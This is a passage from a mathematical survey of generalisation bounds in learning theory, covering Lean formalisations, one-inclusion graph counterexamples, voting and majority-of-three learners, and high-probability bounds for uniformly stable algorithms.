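### Measurability

Boucheron and colleagues assume a finite or countable class and leave the extension to separable processes for the exercises. Steinwart and Christmann index the class by a separable metric space and require each function value to vary continuously with the index. Sonoda and colleagues make a similar assumption and find that the risk must also be continuous in the index. They prove this continuity from a uniform bound on the functions and a mild condition on the index space, a combination they could not find in the standard texts.

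Vershynin avoids the measurability problem by defining the expected supremum as the supremum of the expected maxima over finite subsets. This is enough for bounding a mean, but a high-probability bound concerns the supremum itself, which must therefore be a random variable. Networks stored on a computer don't have this problem, because their weights have finite precision and so the class is finite.

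### The ratio-type inequality of Györfi and colleagues

Many papers on network regression replace Talagrand's inequality by Theorem 11.4 of Györfi and colleagues. One example is Kohler and Langer's *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression estimates* (2021). The theorem applies to squared loss when outcomes and predictors have absolute value at most B, with B ≥ 1. Let h_f be the excess loss relative to the true regression function and H_n(f) its sample average, as before. For α, β > 0 and 0 < ε ≤ 1/2, the probability that some f in F satisfies

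E[h_f] − H_n(f) ≥ ε(α + β + E[h_f])

is at most

14 · N · exp(−ε²(1 − ε)αn/(214(1 + ε)B⁴)).

Here N is the largest covering number of F at radius βε/(20B) over all sets of n inputs, where the distance between two functions is their average absolute difference on those inputs.

Because the permitted deviation grows with the excess risk, as the Bernstein condition allows, the inequality has the effect of localisation without a fixed-point equation. With ε = 1/2, rearranging gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every f in F,

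E[h_f] ≤ 2H_n(f) + β + 2,568·B⁴·log(14N/δ)/n.

This has the same form as the bound we derived for ReLU networks from a finite cover and Bernstein's inequality. That bound had the constant 112/3 and a factor of B², but its cover had to be accurate at every possible input. In the theorem of Györfi and colleagues, the cover only has to be accurate on n inputs at a time, so we can use the earlier cover based on the pseudo-dimension. However, the constant is about 69 times as large when B = 1.

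We can reduce the factor B⁴ to B² by dividing all outcomes and predictors by B, applying the theorem with bound 1 and converting back. The covering number stays the same. Kohler and Langer let the bound grow like log n to handle unbounded outcomes. With B = log n and n = 10,000, rescaling makes the last term about 85 times smaller.

A single cover also gives a weaker bound for rich classes. If log N(r) is of order 1/r, balancing the terms gives a rate of n^(−1/2), whereas localisation with chaining can give n^(−2/3). For a network of fixed size, the single-cover bound is worse by at most a logarithmic factor, as in the earlier comparison with Dudley's integral.

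Kohler and Langer use the inequality to bound an expected error by integrating the tail. As with Schmidt-Hieber's proof, a reader who needs a high-probability bound can stop before the integration and bound H_n(f̂) on the observed sample.

### What Lean has checked

Sonoda and colleagues have used the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, to formalise Massart's lemma for finite classes, Dudley's integral and the high-probability bound based on McDiarmid's inequality. They also apply the theory to linear predictors. If the absolute weights sum to at most W and no input coordinate exceeds X in absolute value, the complexity in d dimensions is at most XW√(2 log(2d)/n).

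Zhang and colleagues added a form of localisation by formalising Wainwright's Theorem 13.5, which bounds the error of least squares on the training inputs when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s. The theorem requires the class of differences from the true function to be star-shaped. If δ⋆ is the critical radius, a fixed point of the local complexity, then for every t ≥ δ⋆ the mean squared error on those inputs exceeds 16tδ⋆ with probability at most exp(−ntδ⋆/(2s²)). They point to Wainwright's Corollary 14.15 for a bound on new inputs.

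The proof uses Gaussian concentration in place of Talagrand's inequality. A K-Lipschitz function of independent standard normal variables exceeds its mean by more than K√(2t) with probability at most e^(−t). If the noise is standard normal and every function in the class has root mean square at most u on the sample, the supremum of the noise averages is a Lipschitz function of the noise with constant u/√n. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), it therefore exceeds its mean by at most u√(2t/n), so a smaller radius u gives a smaller bound on the fluctuation.

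The library has about 30,000 lines and took about 500 hours of supervised work with an AI coding agent. The agent proved about 15% of the declarations without human help. The formal proofs required assumptions that textbooks usually omit, such as integrability of the supremum. Lean checks whether a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the intended one. Three draft statements were false. The AI's reviews missed these errors, and the researchers found them by constructing counterexamples.

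A Lean proof of the ReLU bound through Talagrand's inequality would need Bousquet's inequality, the contraction lemma for Lipschitz losses and a covering bound for neural networks. Neither paper lists any of these among its main results, but Zhang and colleagues have formalised the sub-additivity of entropy, from which the proof of Bousquet's inequality starts. Bennett's and Bernstein's inequalities are available in another proof assistant, Isabelle. For neural networks, Sonoda and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Bagnall and Stewart in a third proof assistant, Coq, but it covers only finite sets of weights.

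### A reading order

A reader with undergraduate probability can begin with the Rademacher chapter of Mohri and colleagues or of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. Both give a full proof of the bound based on McDiarmid's inequality. Vershynin is a good next step for sums of independent variables, symmetrisation and chaining. The book requires a solid course in probability but no measure theory, and the second edition expands the introductory material for readers with an undergraduate background.

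Chapters 2, 6 and 12 of Boucheron and colleagues then lead from Hoeffding's inequality to Bousquet's. For localisation, the tutorial by Ohn and Kim is easier to start with than Koltchinskii's monograph, and Wainwright's Chapters 13 and 14 cover regression in detail. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) also proves local complexity bounds from Dudley's integral.

For neural networks, Bach's *Learning Theory from First Principles* focuses on algorithms people can run in practice. Anthony and Bartlett cover the pseudo-dimension, and Chapter 11 of Györfi et al. contains the ratio-type inequality. Giné and Nickl are most useful for checking exact assumptions.

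## When does a good expected bound fail, and how can it be repaired?

A learner can have the best possible expected bound and still fail badly on some samples. One version of the one-inclusion graph algorithm has expected error at most 1/(n + 1) on a simple class, yet its error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/(2n + 1) over the draw of the sample. If the labels are noiseless, voting over predictors trained on different parts of the data removes this heavy tail.

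### The one-inclusion graph

In binary classification where every label equals f(x) for some unknown target f in a class F of VC dimension d, the lowest possible risk is zero. A predictor's excess risk is therefore its error rate.

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1988), in *Predicting 0, 1-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points*, proposed predicting the label of one test input at a time. Their method builds a graph from the n training inputs and the test input. Its vertices are the labellings of these n + 1 inputs that F can produce, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at exactly one input. A rule that depends only on the inputs gives each edge a direction.

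Either one or two vertices match the training labels. If there is one, it determines the test label. If there are two, they differ only at the test input, so an edge joins them, and the algorithm predicts the test label given by the vertex the edge points to. Doing this for every possible test input defines a predictor, which need not belong to F.

The error bound follows from a leave-one-out argument. We draw n + 1 examples, hold out each in turn, and predict its label from the other n. All n + 1 examples have the same distribution, so the expected error equals the expected fraction of mistakes. The graph and its directions are the same whichever example we hold out. A mistake on the i-th example means that the edge for that input points away from the true labelling, so the number of mistakes is the number of edges leaving the true labelling, its out-degree.

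It remains to direct the edges so that no vertex has out-degree above d. Haussler and colleagues proved that any set of vertices in this graph has at most d times as many edges among its members as it has members. By Hall's marriage theorem, we can then assign every edge to one of its two end points so that no vertex receives more than d. Directing each edge away from its assigned vertex gives

E[R(f̂)] ≤ d/(n + 1).

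*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (Li, Long and Srinivasan, 2001) showed that this bound is optimal up to a factor that tends to 1. An ERM can be worse by a factor of order log(n/d). Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the one-inclusion graph algorithm also has the best possible high-probability bound, of order (d + log(1/δ))/n.

However, the leave-one-out proof only limits the number of mistakes within each set of n + 1 inputs, and mistakes from many different sets can all involve the same n training inputs.

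### A counterexample from coding theory

*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) refuted the conjecture with examples in which the mistakes coincide in this way. In the simplest example, F contains the zero function and all functions that are 1 at a single integer and 0 elsewhere, so d = 1. The inputs are uniform on {1, …, 2n}, and the target is the zero function.

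For n + 1 distinct inputs, the graph is a star with the all-zero labelling at the centre and an edge to each labelling that contains a single 1. The centre may have out-degree 1, so for every set of n + 1 inputs we can choose one input at which the algorithm wrongly predicts 1 after training on the other n.

Choosing this input at random does little harm. The probability that a given training set has t or more mistakes is below 1/t!, so errors much above log(n)/n are very rare. Aden-Ali and colleagues instead coordinate the choices with a Varshamov–Tenengolts code, a type of error-correcting code. For a fixed remainder a, a training set is bad if the sum of its elements leaves remainder a on division by 2n + 1. Removing x from a set of n + 1 inputs lowers the sum by x, and the numbers 1, …, 2n all leave different remainders. At most one removal can therefore produce a bad training set, and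 if one does, we choose that x as the input for the mistake.

These choices never conflict, so after training on a bad set the algorithm predicts 1 at every input it has not seen. It has not seen n of the 2n inputs, so its error is 1/2. There are 2n + 1 possible remainders, so for some a, at least a fraction 1/(2n + 1) of the training sets are bad.

For n = 2, the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and we divide by 5. With a = 0, the bad training sets are {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Each of the four sets of three inputs contains exactly one bad training set. For example, {1, 2, 3} contains {2, 3}, so the algorithm errs at 1 after training on {2, 3}. It also errs at 4, because {2, 3, 4} contains {2, 3}.

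A real sample may contain repeated inputs, but the same construction works for each number of distinct inputs. Repeats leave more inputs unseen, so the error on a bad sample is still at least 1/2. At n = 10,000, the mean error is at most 0.0001, but no guarantee below 1/2 is possible for δ < 1/20,001.

An ERM for this class errs on at most one of the 2n inputs. The one-inclusion predictor can do much worse because it may equal 1 at many inputs and so lie outside F. The supremum Z over F does not bound this predictor's generalisation gap, so concentration of Z cannot help.

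The general theorem covers every class of finite VC dimension on a countable domain that contains arbitrarily large stars of this kind, such as intervals or half-planes. For δ between a constant times d/n and a small constant, some version of the algorithm with out-degree at most d + 1 has error

R(f̂) ≥ c·d/(nδ) with probability at least δ,

for some distribution and target. The proof uses about 4δn remainders instead of one, and allows d mistakes in each set of inputs. More training sets are then bad, but each is responsible for fewer mistakes. Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of the same order, so no general argument can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

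The December 2022 version of the theorem misprints δ as 1 − δ. With 1 − δ, the error would be of order d/(nδ) on nearly every sample, so for small δ its mean would far exceed (d + 1)/(n + 1), the expected bound for the same algorithm. The proof gives the bound with probability at least δ, and *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) states the result in this form.

### When good samples offset bad ones

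With noisy labels, an improper learner can have negative excess risk over the best predictor in F, so large failures can happen more often than Markov's inequality would allow.

The progressive mixture rule combines N predictors. After i examples, it weights each predictor in proportion to exp(−λ × its total loss so far), and hᵢ is the weighted average of the predictors. After n examples, the rule returns the average of h₀, …, hₙ. The loss ℓ must be exp-concave, which means that exp(−λℓ) is a concave function of the prediction. Squared loss on [−1, 1] satisfies this with λ = 1/8.

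To bound the expected excess risk, we add one new example to the n training examples and let Wᵢ be the average, over the N predictors, of exp(−λ × total loss on the first i examples). By exp-concavity, the loss of hᵢ on the next example is at most −log(W_(i+1)/Wᵢ)/λ. Adding these bounds cancels the intermediate terms, so the total loss of h₀, …, hₙ exceeds that of the best single predictor by at most log(N)/λ. Since each hᵢ is independent of the next example, taking expectations and dividing by n + 1 gives an expected excess risk of at most log(N)/(λ(n + 1)).

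Audibert proved that the tail is much slower, using just two constant predictors. As an example, take squared loss, predictors equal to ½ and −½, and labels ±1 where +1 has probability (1 + γ)/2 for a small γ > 0. If q is the average weight of the better predictor, ½, the rule predicts q − ½ and its excess risk is

(1 − q)(2γ − q).

On a typical sample, q is well above 2γ and the excess is negative. The excess can be as low as about −1/4, because predicting 0 is better than predicting either ½ or −½. If −1 labels happen to gain an early and lasting majority, q falls below 2γ and the excess can approach 2γ. For n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, 2γ is 0.02, while the expected bound is 0.00055.

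Audibert shows that for every large n, there is some δ and some distribution for which the excess is at least c√(log(e/δ)/n) with probability at least δ. The 1/n rate therefore holds only in expectation. The star algorithm described earlier avoids this problem.

*Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression* (Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) showed that the failure is more severe in linear regression, using the Forster–Warmuth estimator. Let |y| ≤ m, let the inputs x ∈ ℝᵈ be unrestricted, and let ŵ be the least-squares weights. The leverage of a test input x is h(x) = xᵀA⁻¹x, where A is the sum of xxᵀ over the training inputs and the test input. It lies between 0 and 1 and is large for unusual inputs. The estimator predicts (1 − h(x))²·⟨ŵ, x⟩, which shrinks the least-squares prediction at such inputs.

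Its expected bound also comes from leaving one example out. Among n + 1 examples, let uⱼ be the least-squares prediction for the j-th example when we train on the others, and hⱼ its leverage. If we fit all n + 1 examples, the residual at the j-th is (1 − hⱼ)(uⱼ − yⱼ). This fit has total squared error no higher than that of the best linear predictor, so the expected excess risk is at most the mean of the average over j of

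((1 − hⱼ)²uⱼ − yⱼ)² − (1 − hⱼ)²(uⱼ − yⱼ)² ≤ 2hⱼyⱼ².

The inequality holds because the terms in uⱼyⱼ cancel and those in uⱼ² sum to at most zero. The leverages sum to at most d, so the expected excess risk is at most 2m²d/(n + 1). Mourtada and colleagues prove a similar bound, 8m²d/(n + 1), for truncated least squares, which clips predictions to [−m, m].

Neither estimator has a useful high-probability bound. Let d = 1, and let (x, y) be (1, m) with probability 1 − 1/n and (√n, 0) with probability 1/n. For large n, the best linear predictor has slope about m/2 and risk about m²/2. If the rare point (√n, 0) appears K times in the sample, the least-squares slope is about m/(K + 1). The next table gives the excess risk of truncated least squares for large n.

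| Rare points K | Probability | Excess risk, in units of m² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.368 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.184 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.06 |
| 4 or more | 0.019 | at least 0.14 |

The probabilities do not shrink as n grows. Markov's inequality does not apply here because the excess risk can be negative. If we applied it to the expected bound anyway, with m = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, it would give an excess risk of at most 0.08 with probability at least 0.99. That bound is false, because the excess risk is at least 0.14 on 1.9% of samples. The Forster–Warmuth estimator also has excess risk of at least 0.1m² when K ≥ 4, because its prediction at x = 1 is no larger.

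A learner that returns a linear function has non-negative excess risk, but for every such learner there is a distribution on which even the expected excess risk is of order m². Mourtada and colleagues therefore construct a different non-linear estimator. With probability at least 1 − δ, its excess risk is of order m²(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n. Using it requires knowing m and choosing δ in advance.

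### Splitting the data and selecting a predictor

When labels are noiseless, the simplest repair is confidence boosting, which trains the algorithm separately on k disjoint parts of the data and selects the predictor with the fewest mistakes on held-out examples. By Markov's inequality, each predictor's error exceeds e times its expected value with probability at most 1/e. Because the parts are independent, this happens to all k predictors with probability at most e^(−k), so k of about log(2/δ) is enough to reduce that probability to about δ/2.

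When labels are noiseless, selecting a predictor on held-out data adds little error. The 0-1 loss of a predictor with error r has variance at most r, so by Bernstein's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, its held-out error differs from r by at most order √(r·log(k/δ)/n) + log(k/δ)/n. This difference shrinks as r does, which makes a predictor with small error easy to recognise.

The main cost comes from splitting. If half of the data is for training, each part has only n/(2k) examples, so the error bound becomes of order

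d·log(1/δ)/n.

The logarithm multiplies d instead of being added to it. Haussler and colleagues used this method to obtain a high-probability bound for their algorithm. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives upper bounds for problems where an input can have several correct labels. The term log(1/δ) is added to the dimension when training reveals all correct labels, and multiplies it when training reveals only whether a proposed label is correct.

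### Why noisy labels make selection more expensive

With noisy labels, splitting may require many more parts. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, considers an excess risk X between −1 and 1 with mean ε. Since X can be negative, we can only apply Markov's inequality to 1 + X, which gives

Pr(X ≥ 2ε) ≤ (1 + ε)/(1 + 2ε) ≈ 1 − ε.

A single run may therefore be good with probability only about ε, so we need about log(1/δ)/ε runs. For ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.005, this requires about 540 parts. With noiseless labels, 8 parts are enough for the same factor of 2.

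Comparing the candidates also requires more data. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the held-out error rate of even a perfect classifier has standard deviation 0.0042 on 5,000 examples. With noiseless labels, the standard deviation is 0.0004 for a classifier that errs on 0.1% of inputs. Comparing two candidates on the same examples removes the noise they share, but not the noise on examples where they disagree.

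Some of this added error is unavoidable. Audibert proved that any learner that has to return one of N given predictors can have expected excess risk of order √(log(N)/n). *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) calls empirical risk minimisers and their penalised variants "really poor algorithms" for this task. Under squared loss, averaging the predictors with the star algorithm avoids this slower rate, but the learner still has to find a good predictor among them.

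### Voting over prefixes

Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, avoid splitting the data by training on overlapping parts of it. They train a predictor on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1 and take a majority vote of these predictors. The result applies to any learner that ignores the order of its examples and makes at most M leave-one-out mistakes on every noiseless sample, where M may grow with the sample size. For the one-inclusion graph, M = d.

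**From mistakes to risk.** Example t + 1 is independent of f̂_t, so we can test f̂_t on it. Let W_t be 1 if f̂_t makes a mistake on this example and 0 otherwise. Given the first t examples, W_t has mean R(f̂_t). Bounding the sum of these risks using the number of mistakes made in sequence is called online-to-batch conversion.

The sum of the differences R(f̂_t) − W_t is a martingale, but the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality would allow fluctuations of order √n. Freedman's inequality, the martingale version of Bernstein's, uses the variance instead. Let D₁, D₂, … have mean zero given the past and be at most b, and let V be the sum of their variances given the past. Then

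Pr(Σ D_t ≥ s and V ≤ v) ≤ exp(−s²/(2(v + bs/3))).

The variance of W_t given the past is at most R(f̂_t), so the fluctuation is small when the risks are small. Aden-Ali and colleagues use a simpler bound of the same kind. For η > 0 and W between 0 and 1, convexity gives exp(−ηW) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−η))W. Taking means step by step and applying Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

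Σ R(f̂_t) ≤ [η·Σ W_t + log(2/δ)]/(1 − e^(−η)).

**Bounding the number of mistakes.** The leave-one-out bound limits the mean of Σ W_t, but we need a bound that holds with high probability. For this, we go through the sample backwards. Suppose we know the first t + 1 examples but not their order, and also know all later examples in order. Each of the t + 1 examples is then equally likely to be the last of them. By the leave-one-out bound, the probability that f̂_t errs on it is at most M/(t + 1). All later mistakes are already determined, because the predictors do not depend on the order of their training examples. The same exponential argument, applied in this backward order, gives, with probability at least 1 − δ/2 and for any λ > 0,

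Σ W_t ≤ ((e^λ − 1)/λ)·M·Σ 1/(t + 1) + log(2/δ)/λ.

**Suffix averaging.** Starting the average at t = n/4 keeps the sum of 1/(t + 1) below log 4, or about 1.39. Starting at t = 1 would make the sum grow like log n, reaching 8.8 at n = 10,000. Dropping the predictors trained on the smallest prefixes therefore removes a logarithmic factor.

With λ = 0.82 and η = 0.78, dividing by the 3n/4 predictors gives an average risk of at most

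4.82·(M + log(2/δ))/n.

The calculation gives a coefficient of about 4.80 for log(2/δ) and 4.12 for M. The published proof uses log 4 + ½ instead of log 4, which would raise the coefficient of M to 5.6. The extra ½ is unnecessary, so the constant 4.82 is correct.

If the majority vote is wrong at some input, at least half of the predictors are wrong there. The error of the vote is therefore at most twice the average error. For the one-inclusion graph, this gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

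R(f̂) ≤ 9.64·(d + log(2/δ))/n.

This holds even for the directions in the counterexample, since they satisfy the same leave-one-out bound. The next table compares the three guarantees for d = 10 and n = 10,000. Here, splitting uses half of the data for selection, with 6 parts in the first row and 15 in the second.

| δ | Markov | Splitting and selecting | Voting over prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
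| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.024 |

The price is computation. Voting requires 7,500 predictors in this example, and a one-inclusion graph can have on the order of n^d vertices.

The progressive mixture rule also averages predictors trained on prefixes of the data, but its deviations still shrink slowly as n grows. With noisy labels, even the best predictor's losses have substantial variance, so the online-to-batch step introduces fluctuations of order 1/√n.

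The method also works for noiseless regression with absolute loss, where averaging the predictions avoids the factor of 2. For monotone functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1], it gives an error of order log(1/δ)/n. A standard covering-number bound for ERMs gives only order 1/√n for the same class.

### The majority vote of three

A much simpler learner also has an optimal tail. Split the sample into three blocks of m = n/3 examples, train an ERM on each, and take the majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three predictors are wrong. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the sets of inputs on which they err, the error is at most

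Pr(E₁ ∩ E₂) + Pr(E₁ ∩ E₃) + Pr(E₂ ∩ E₃),

where each probability is over a new input.

In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali and colleagues bounded the mean of this sum. Let p(x) be the probability, over training blocks, that the ERM errs at x. Two independent ERMs both err at x with probability p(x)². They grouped the inputs for which p(x) is between 2^(−i) and 2^(−i+1). The usual ERM bound, applied within a group, shows that the group has probability at most of order i·2^i·d/n, because the ERM would err less often than 2^(−i) on a more probable group. Multiplying by p(x)² gives order i·2^(−i)·d/n, and summing over i gives order d/n. Their high-probability bound had an extra factor of log log(min(n/d, 1/δ)) on the d/n term.

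Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, removed this factor in June 2026 by bounding high moments. For an integer q, let p(x₁, …, x_q) be the probability that one ERM errs at all q inputs. If these are independent new inputs,

E[Pr(E₁ ∩ E₂)^q] = E[p(x₁, …, x_q)²].

The proof bounds the right-hand side one input at a time. Suppose the ERM errs at x₁, …, x_(k−1), an event of probability p_(k−1), and let α(x) be the conditional probability that it also errs at x. The key lemma is

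Pr(α(x) > a) ≤ (160/(am))·(d·log(e/a) + log(e/p_(k−1))).

To see why, let G be the set where α(x) > a. Given the earlier errors, the ERM errs on more than a fraction a of G on average. It therefore errs on more than a/2 of G with unconditional probability at least a·p_(k−1)/2. The ERM is correct on all its training examples, about m·Pr(G) of which lie in G. If G were large, the VC bound would put the probability of that much error on G below a·p_(k−1)/2, so G must be small.

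Because the moment contains α(x)², we integrate 2a·Pr(α(x) > a) over a. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the lemma, so the integral does not produce a factor of log n. Each new input contributes a factor of order (d + q)/m, after the proof keeps track of log(e/p_(k−1)) through the recursion. The result is

‖Pr(E₁ ∩ E₂)‖_q ≤ 62,400·(d + q)/m.

Adding the three pairs gives 561,600·(d + q)/n. This grows linearly in q, so the moment form of Markov's inequality with q of about log(1/δ) gives a logarithmic tail. With probability at least 1 − δ,

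R(f̂) ≤ 10⁷·(d + log(1/δ))/n.

For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, this bound falls below 1 only at about 146 million examples, compared with about 150 examples for voting over prefixes. The theorem shows that three predictors are enough for the optimal rate, but its constant is too large for practical guarantees. Rawal first found a longer proof. The two researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro to look for simplifications, which led to the recursion above.

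This result requires separate blocks. An earlier learner by Simon also used three ERMs, but trained them on the first third, the first two thirds and all of the data. Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that this learner's error can be of order (d/n)·log log(n/d) with probability at least 2/3.

### What carries over to neural networks

Held-out selection works for networks without any assumption about the labels. For ten networks, 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound show that the selected network's error rate is at most 0.039 above the lowest of the ten. Selection can therefore discard a failed training run if at least one network is good. If the networks share a training sample and differ only in their random seeds, selection cannot repair a failure caused by the sample.

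We can also train three networks on separate thirds of the data and let them vote. The theorem of Rawal and Zhivotovskiy applies if the labels are noiseless, some network of the chosen architecture computes the target exactly, and each trained network fits its third of the data without error. Their proof also allows an independent random seed for each network. In this setting, d is the VC dimension of the architecture. For the earlier network with 11,301 weights and three layers, pL·log p is about 316,000. If we take this as the VC dimension, we would need about 3 million examples to get a bound below 1, even with the constant 9.64.

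These theorems give no guarantee for a vote of networks when the labels are noisy, because the labels no longer come from a function in the class, even if the networks fit every one in the training set. Voting may still improve accuracy in practice, but a high-probability bound needs another argument, such as a test on held-out data or a proof that the training algorithm is stable.

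## What if only the training algorithm is controlled, not the whole class?

If replacing one training example never changes the learned predictor's loss at any point by more than γ, the expected generalisation gap is at most γ, however large the class. For losses in [0, L], the gap on a single sample of n examples is at most of order γ log(1/δ) + L√(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. The first high-probability bound of this kind, from 2002, was larger by a factor of about √n, and a result from August 2026 removed the last unnecessary factor.

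Controlling the algorithm can work where the supremum Z is too large. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) describes convex problems with d parameters in which some ERMs have a generalisation error √d times that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one or a few examples at a time. A bound that covers every ERM therefore cannot explain why SGD generalises better.

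### Uniform stability and the expected gap

Write F(S, z) for the loss at z of the predictor that the algorithm learns from the sample S. The algorithm is deterministic for now. It has uniform stability γ if

|F(S, z) − F(S′, z)| ≤ γ

for every point z and all samples S and S′ that differ in one example.

To bound the expected gap, draw a new example z′ᵢ and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ. Swapping zᵢ and z′ᵢ does not change their joint distribution, so F(S⁽ⁱ⁾, zᵢ) has the same mean as F(S, z′ᵢ), which is E[R(f̂)]. Hence

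E[R(f̂) − R_n(f̂)] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[F(S⁽ⁱ⁾, zᵢ) − F(S, zᵢ)] ≤ γ.

The same argument shows that the mean is at least −γ. Markov's inequality does not turn this into a tail bound, because the gap can be negative.

### How McDiarmid's inequality loses a factor of √n

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, applied McDiarmid's inequality to the gap itself. Replacing one example changes the risk by at most γ. It changes the empirical risk by at most γ through the other n − 1 examples and by at most L/n through the replaced one. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

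R(f̂) − R_n(f̂) ≤ γ + (2γ + L/n)·√(n log(1/δ)/2).

The stability term is of order γ√(n log(1/δ)), which is about √n times the bound on the mean. When γ = 1/√n, this term does not shrink as n grows.

This value of γ is typical. For a convex loss, a common way to make a learner stable is to add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the empirical risk. A larger λ makes the learner more stable, with γ of order 1/(λn), but the penalty adds an error of order λ. These two orders are equal at λ = 1/√n, where γ is also of order 1/√n.

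McDiarmid's inequality gives a loose bound here because it adds the change in the risk to the change in the empirical risk. Replacing one example changes the loss function slightly at every point, which usually shifts both averages by similar amounts, so the changes largely cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

### From √n to no extra factor

Feldman and Vondrák (2018) reduced the stability term to order √(γL log(1/δ)). They imagined running the algorithm on many independent samples and selecting a run with nearly the largest gap. If the selection rule is stable, the expected gap of the selected run is small, which limits how often a single run can have a large gap.

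Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, obtained a term linear in γ. They first bounded the gap by the gap on a smaller sample of n′ examples. With L = 1, the earlier argument gives order γ√n′ + 1/√n′, and setting n′ = 1/γ makes this 2√γ, which already recovers the 2018 rate. They then cut off extreme values of the centred loss, which reduces its range, and repeated both steps. This takes about log n rounds, which adds a factor of log n to the bound.

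*Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) gave a shorter proof and replaced log(n/δ) with log(1/δ). *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed the remaining log n.

The next table evaluates these bounds for γ = 0.01, n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and L = 1. The third column sets the unspecified constants to 1. The last column gives the full guarantee with explicit constants, including the sampling term.

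| Year | Stability term | Value | Full guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | 2.15 | 3.1 |
| 2018 | √(γL log(1/δ)) | 0.21 | 2.9 |
| 2019, February | γ log n · log(n/δ) | 1.27 | constant unspecified |
| 2019, October | γ log n · log(1/δ) | 0.42 | 60 |
| 2026 | γ log(1/δ) | 0.046 | 4.2 |

The sampling term √(log(1/δ)/n) adds only 0.021 to the values in the third column, so the 2026 bound is on the order of 0.07. However, every guarantee in the last column is vacuous.

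### A sum of weakly dependent terms

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy reduced the problem to bounding a sum. Let

gᵢ = E[F(S⁽ⁱ⁾, z) − F(S⁽ⁱ⁾, zᵢ)],

where the mean is over the replacement z′ᵢ and a new point z. The predictor learned from S⁽ⁱ⁾ does not depend on zᵢ, so gᵢ has mean zero when the other examples are fixed and only zᵢ is random. Using S⁽ⁱ⁾ instead of S changes each of the two losses by at most γ. The generalisation gap therefore differs from (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ by at most 2γ.

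Next, we split gᵢ into kᵢ + hᵢ, where kᵢ is the mean of gᵢ given zᵢ. Let F̄(z) be the mean of F(S, z) over all samples S. Then kᵢ = E[F̄(z)] − F̄(zᵢ), so the kᵢ are independent. Their average is the sampling error of the fixed function F̄, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds.

The remainder hᵢ has mean zero given zᵢ alone, and also given all examples except zᵢ. Replacing any other example zⱼ changes hᵢ by at most 2γ.

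A calculation of the second moment shows why double centring removes the factor √n. For i ≠ j, subtracting from hᵢ its average over zⱼ, and from hⱼ its average over zᵢ, leaves E[hᵢhⱼ] unchanged. Each of these differences has root mean square at most γ, because the values lie in an interval of length 2γ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |E[hᵢhⱼ]| ≤ γ². The second moment of a single hᵢ can be larger, but the Efron–Stein inequality, which adds up the variances due to each example, bounds it by nγ². Adding n such terms and fewer than n² covariances gives

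E[(Σᵢ hᵢ)²] ≤ 2n²γ².

The average of the hᵢ therefore has root mean square at most √2·γ, with no factor of √n.

This simple argument already gives a useful guarantee in the worked case. The averages of the hᵢ and kᵢ are uncorrelated, and the second has variance at most L²/(4n), so their sum has root mean square at most √(0.0002 + 0.000025) = 0.015. By Chebyshev's inequality, the sum exceeds 0.15 with probability at most 0.01. Adding the 2γ from the reduction gives a gap of at most 0.17 with probability at least 99%. Feldman and Vondrák's 2018 bound on the second moment, 16γ² + 2/n, gives a gap of at most 0.42 with the same probability.

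Chebyshev's inequality grows like 1/√δ, however. At δ = 0.0001 the guarantee is 1.52, so a logarithmic dependence on δ requires higher moments.

### The proof without log n

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove that, for every p ≥ 2,

‖R(f̂) − R_n(f̂)‖_p ≤ 33pγ + L√(2p/n).

The earlier proof grouped the examples into nested blocks and added a term of order pγ to the bound at each of about log₂ n levels. The new proof treats all the examples together, starting with the case where they are random signs ε₁, …, εₙ.

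When the variables are random signs εᵢ, double centring implies that hᵢ = εᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ depends only on the other signs and has mean zero. Let β be the largest change in hᵢ when another sign flips, and let t = c/(nβ) for a small constant c. If the mean of exp(t·|Σᵢ hᵢ|) is at most a constant, then the p-th moment norm of the sum is at most of order pnβ, as required.

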